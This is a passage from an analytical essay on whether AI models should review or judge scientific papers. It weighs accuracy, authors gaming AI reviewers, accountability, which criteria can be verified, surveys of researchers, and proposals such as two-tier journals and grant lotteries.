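Nobody has shown that models are this good at verdicts, and King and Worthington's experiment compared only advice to authors. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, passes on further objections from other researchers. Nearly all the papers were quantitative or empirical, and a model compared the reviews using criteria that a model had generated, although King and Worthington had experts check the criteria. Erz still believes that models review papers very well, and uses them on drafts before showing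 these to colleagues. But Erz sides with those who want peer review to remain human, so better evidence of accuracy would not persuade everyone.

### What King and Worthington would have journals do

King and Worthington's proposals would not let a model decide. In the version that Turner describes, a journal publishes an official prompt for reviewing papers. Authors run it on their draft, revise, and repeat as often as they like. They then submit the paper with the final AI review and a letter explaining any remaining questions or disagreements with the model. The editor reads these alongside a second AI review, which the journal produces with a private prompt. The editor sends hard cases to human reviewers and makes the final decision.

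This procedure lets authors answer the model's criticisms before anyone decides, and it could also spare them a wasted submission. Bloom, who had half-seriously proposed something similar, asked Claude to review a paper he had under review at a leading cognitive science journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had asked for Claude's review before submitting.

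King and Worthington acknowledge "concerning downsides" to the changes they discuss. Dolan, reporting on their work, raises the worry that widespread reliance on AI could make scientific thinking more uniform. If every author in a field revises until the same model returns no more criticisms, papers may grow more alike before an editor sees them.

Authors could also learn to get better reviews from the model without improving their research. In the rewriting experiment by Baumann and colleagues, the model that raised papers' scores worked from each paper and its AI review. Authors would also have both under King and Worthington's procedure. The journal's private prompt would help only if the second review didn't reward the same changes in wording.

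Jessica argues that even a tool meant only to inform human reviewers changes what authors do. When good habits such as preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) become universal requirements, authors put less effort into work that earns no credit, such as better theory or exploratory studies.

If the editor in this scheme uses the two AI reviews to identify the hard cases that need human reviewers, and rejects the other papers without reading them, a model has judged the rejected papers without human supervision.

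### Would a more accurate model answer the objections?

Baumann and colleagues set two conditions that any automated reviewing system must meet. It must preserve the variety of expert opinion found in peer review, and authors must not be able to raise their scores easily without improving the science. They found that current AI reviewers fail both. They argue that even a system that met both would not be ready to take over until researchers had settled who is accountable for its failures, how to confirm that it improves outcomes, and how much oversight they would give up for speed.

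The evidence on variety favours adding a model to a group of human reviewers over replacing the group. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. About a quarter of the AI criticisms resembled no human criticism. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers, so a second or third AI reviewer would add less than the first.

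Greater accuracy would weaken this objection for questions that have a right answer. A journal doesn't need three opinions about whether a sum is correct if one judge is almost never wrong. It would still need several opinions on questions where informed people reasonably disagree, such as whether a new theory deserves attention, because a single model's answer would settle the disagreement for everyone who used it.

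Gaming is a different problem, because a model that is very accurate on papers written without it in mind can be much less accurate once authors know what raises its scores. A venue that wants to rely on a measured accuracy would have to measure it again on papers rewritten to score higher, and repeat the test as authors learn more.

Even if a model were accurate, someone would need to answer for its mistakes. If it misjudged only one paper in 1,000, it would still misjudge about 25 of the 24,661 submissions to ICML 2026. Their authors would need a person who could reverse the decision.

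### Does judging knowledge belong to a community of peers?

Some objections concern who has the right to judge. Schintler and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Examination of the Ethics of AI-Mediated Peer Review*, argue that the legitimacy of AI-driven review depends on its fit with the scientific ethos, the moral and intellectual norms of proper scholarly conduct. They don't rule AI out, and they note that bias, abuse and lack of transparency already damage the credibility of human review.

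Times Higher Education's *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review* takes a firmer position. It points out that authors can question and persuade a human reviewer, and doubts that they would try as hard to persuade a bot. If they didn't, peer review might improve papers less. Researchers could test this part of the argument, for example by comparing how much authors revise after human and AI reviews.

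In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) raises the related concern that models trained on human annotators' preferences reflect what the developer and its annotators considered a good answer. The OpenAI models that Verma studied strongly emphasized caring, tolerance of other views, benevolence and self-directed thinking. These are reasonable qualities in a chatbot, but no field of research chose them as its standard for deciding which papers to trust.

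If models became more accurate than people, the argument from community would be much weaker on matters of fact. A proof with a gap is incomplete even if every specialist likes it. The argument is much stronger on questions about what a field should value, because its members will live with the result and so have a claim to decide.

A research community might not need one of its members to read every paper. Researchers could debate the criteria, choose a model, publish its error rates and keep the power to withdraw it. Scientific publishing has worked without routine outside review before. *Nature* did not send every paper to outside reviewers until 1973. But its editors were people whom researchers could argue with. A community can also withdraw a faulty model only if it notices the faults, and researchers who stopped reviewing altogether might gradually lose the practice they need to notice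 them.

Turner distinguishes between advice and decisions. In an earlier paper, Turner and two colleagues wanted AI to handle quality control and humans to judge novelty and feasibility. Turner now thinks this may have been too conservative about the advice models can give authors. But Turner still wants an accountable person to decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal, because that is a judgement about what a field should read. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), the computer scientist James Zou, an organiser of Agents4Science, similarly found that AI is excellent at spotting gaps in papers but that judgement calls still need humans.

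### Which criteria have an answer that anyone can check?

Wang, Spinde and colleagues give a more exact reason for treating importance differently from correctness. They took ten criteria from thirteen sets of review guidelines and asked how far anyone can tell, at the time of the decision, whether a paper meets each one.

| Can anyone establish the truth when the venue decides? | Criteria |
|---|---|
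| Fairly reliably | Completeness of reporting |
| Partly | Technical correctness, adequacy of methods, coverage of earlier research, reproducibility, ethics |
| No | Novelty, importance, fit with the venue, clarity |

A reader can see from the manuscript whether it reports the sample size. Other problems may emerge only later, since a deep error in the analysis may stay hidden for years and promised data may turn out to be incomplete. Clarity belongs in a third group because it depends on what the reader already knows.

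Wang, Spinde and colleagues argue that better models would not remove this difficulty, because developers have no reliable answers to train or test them on. Past reviews record what reviewers thought of a paper, which may have depended on their expertise, tastes and effort. A model that reproduced those reviews perfectly would also reproduce the reviewers' inconsistencies. When a venue makes its decision, there is therefore no clear standard for judging whether a model is more accurate than people.

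A journal could test a model's judgement by giving it papers from ten years ago and checking whether it favoured those whose findings other researchers later confirmed. The test would have weaknesses, because the model may have learned the outcomes in training, and unpublished papers had less chance to become influential. It could still reveal a model that does no better than guessing.

The classification can also change as tools improve. If mathematicians submit a proof in a form that a computer can check, its correctness becomes one of the most reliable things about the paper. Someone still has to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the one claimed in the paper.

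UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes a compatible rule for journals, which would limit AI to tasks the journal can validate, give authors a right to respond, and leave human reviewers responsible for final judgements. It also recommends pilot experiments that measure how a system treats novel or risky work as well as how much time it saves. This is sensible, because a journal that measured only time saved would probably judge almost any model a success.

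### What authors and reviewers want

Baumann and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Rao and colleagues in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews. The other 44% may have been in favour or undecided. The figure concerns reviews issued by the conference, and reviewers might well have been less willing to let a model decide alone.

Newer surveys asked different questions. Just over half of the respondents at AAAI-26 found the AI reviews useful, but those reviews carried no score and came alongside human ones. Respondents may have welcomed an extra review without wanting it to determine the outcome. In ICML's small survey, about half wanted a complete ban on using models to review their own papers.

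PREreview, a platform where researchers publish reviews of preprints, expects people to author all reviews. Sansing (2026) set out this expectation in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, in response to reviews that seemed to be AI-written without a declaration and to people who declared their AI use properly but posted several reviews very quickly. The aim is a policy that makes AI use clear without being punitive.

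A survey can help a venue decide whether to offer AI judgement, but a majority can't consent on behalf of an author who objects. ICML let authors choose the policy for their own papers, which respected individual consent better than a vote would have.

### Which tasks could a model do alone?

The people developing the Alignment journal, a venue for AI alignment research, group automated reviewing tools by the human role each would replace or assist. These roles include screening for fraud, making provisional assessments of manuscripts, finding reviewers, writing reviews, combining reviews and settling disputes between authors and reviewers. These tasks differ too much for a single verdict on "AI peer review" to be of much use to a journal. The table applies four tests to the tasks closest to judging a paper.

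| Task | Can someone verify the output? | What does a mistake cost? | Is it easy to reverse? | What agreement is needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and format checks | Yes, in minutes | A short delay | Yes, if the author can reply | Advance notice |
| Error detection | Often, by an expert or the author | Time, or reputation if made public | Yes, while the report stays private | Advance notice |
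| Advice before submission | The author can judge most of it | Wasted work | Yes, the author can ignore it | The author asks for it |
| Screening out papers | Only by reading the rejected papers | A lost chance of full review | Only with an appeal | Explicit consent |
| Scores | Poorly | A wrong decision | Only before the decision | Explicit consent |
| Final decisions | Partly for soundness, not for importance | A lost publication or grant | With an appeal or another venue | Explicit consent |

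A model can run reference and format checks alone if the result is a request to the author rather than an automatic rejection. An author whose reference exists can prove it with a link. Authors can still game these checks. In 2024, NeurIPS tested a model that checked papers against the conference's checklist, and Baumann and colleagues report that it was helpful but gameable. Authors can learn to write a satisfactory answer to a checklist question without doing what the checklist requires.

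**Error detection.** The 45 scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but that their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. The extra errors are worth accepting if the criticisms go privately to authors, who can discard the wrong ones, but not if an editor counts the criticisms against the paper without checking them.

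Advice before submission is the easiest use to defend. The author knows the paper and reads the advice, so strictly speaking the judgement isn't unsupervised. Erz uses models this way. The author also decides which service receives the unpublished text, although co-authors and patients may have an interest in that choice.

A rejection at the screening stage harms the author as much as a final one, even if the organisers regard screening as a preliminary step. Instead of rejecting submissions, a model could sort them by the kind of specialist they need, or pick out those that should go to reviewers first. These uses save less work, but a wrong answer doesn't rule a paper out.

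A venue that lets a model reject papers needs people to read a random sample of the rejected ones. If they read 100 and agree with every rejection, that is fairly good evidence that less than about 3% of all the rejections were wrong, because at a 3% error rate the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. It is weaker evidence for any lower limit, and 3% of 10,000 rejections would still be 300 papers. The venue would also need an appeal process, because checking a sample can correct only the wrong rejections that happen to be in it.

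In Verma's study, six OpenAI models reviewed 137 anonymised manuscripts from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, following the association's guidelines. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini recommended accepting nearly all of them, and o3 and GPT-5 about two thirds. The conference had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. Verma's team had not told the models how many papers the conference could take, so a fairer test would have asked them to rank the papers. Still, a model that recommends accepting nearly everything gives a selective venue little help. Much of what a score is meant to capture, such as novelty and importance, is also impossible to verify at the time.

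Agents4Science came close to an acceptable way of letting models make final decisions, because authors knew the procedure in advance and could immediately submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Its main fault was that nobody looked at the papers the models rejected.

Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson, of the Texas A&M University School of Public Health, have proposed a permanent arrangement with more safeguards (*Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review*, Texas A&M Stories, 2026). AI would review simpler studies, such as surveys done at a single point in time and systematic reviews, which gather the existing research on a question. These papers would appear in a companion journal or carry a label. Human reviewers would assess experiments, studies that follow people over time, qualitative research and other complex work. Authors would consent to AI review, and the journal would use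 a closed system that neither kept manuscripts nor trained on them. People would periodically review a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers, and the journal would use discrepancies and later corrections to recalibrate the system.

If no editor read the papers in the first tier, AI would be judging them unsupervised, but readers would know this and authors would have agreed to it. Patterson accepts that the AI-reviewed tier would be second-class in some ways, and regards this as part of the design because it would reward more rigorous research. Patterson also says that AI reviews need further testing.

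The proposal's weakness is that it sorts papers by the complexity of the study rather than by the harm a mistake could do. Doctors rely on systematic reviews when they choose treatments, so a bad one could harm patients who never consented to the risk. The journal could send any paper likely to affect patient care to human reviewers, however simple its design. It should also include rejected papers in the random sample, or it will repeat the fault of Agents4Science.

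Unsupervised judgement is hardest to defend for research grants. A rejected applicant often has no other funder to approach and may wait a year for the next round. The choice between sound proposals also depends mainly on their importance, and nobody can verify a model's judgement of that. A funder that can't afford careful human judgement at that stage can instead draw lots among the applications that pass a quality check, as the British Academy does for some small grants. Applicants can't improve their odds in a draw by rewording a proposal, and those who lose have a fresh chance next time, whereas the same model might reject the same applicant every year.
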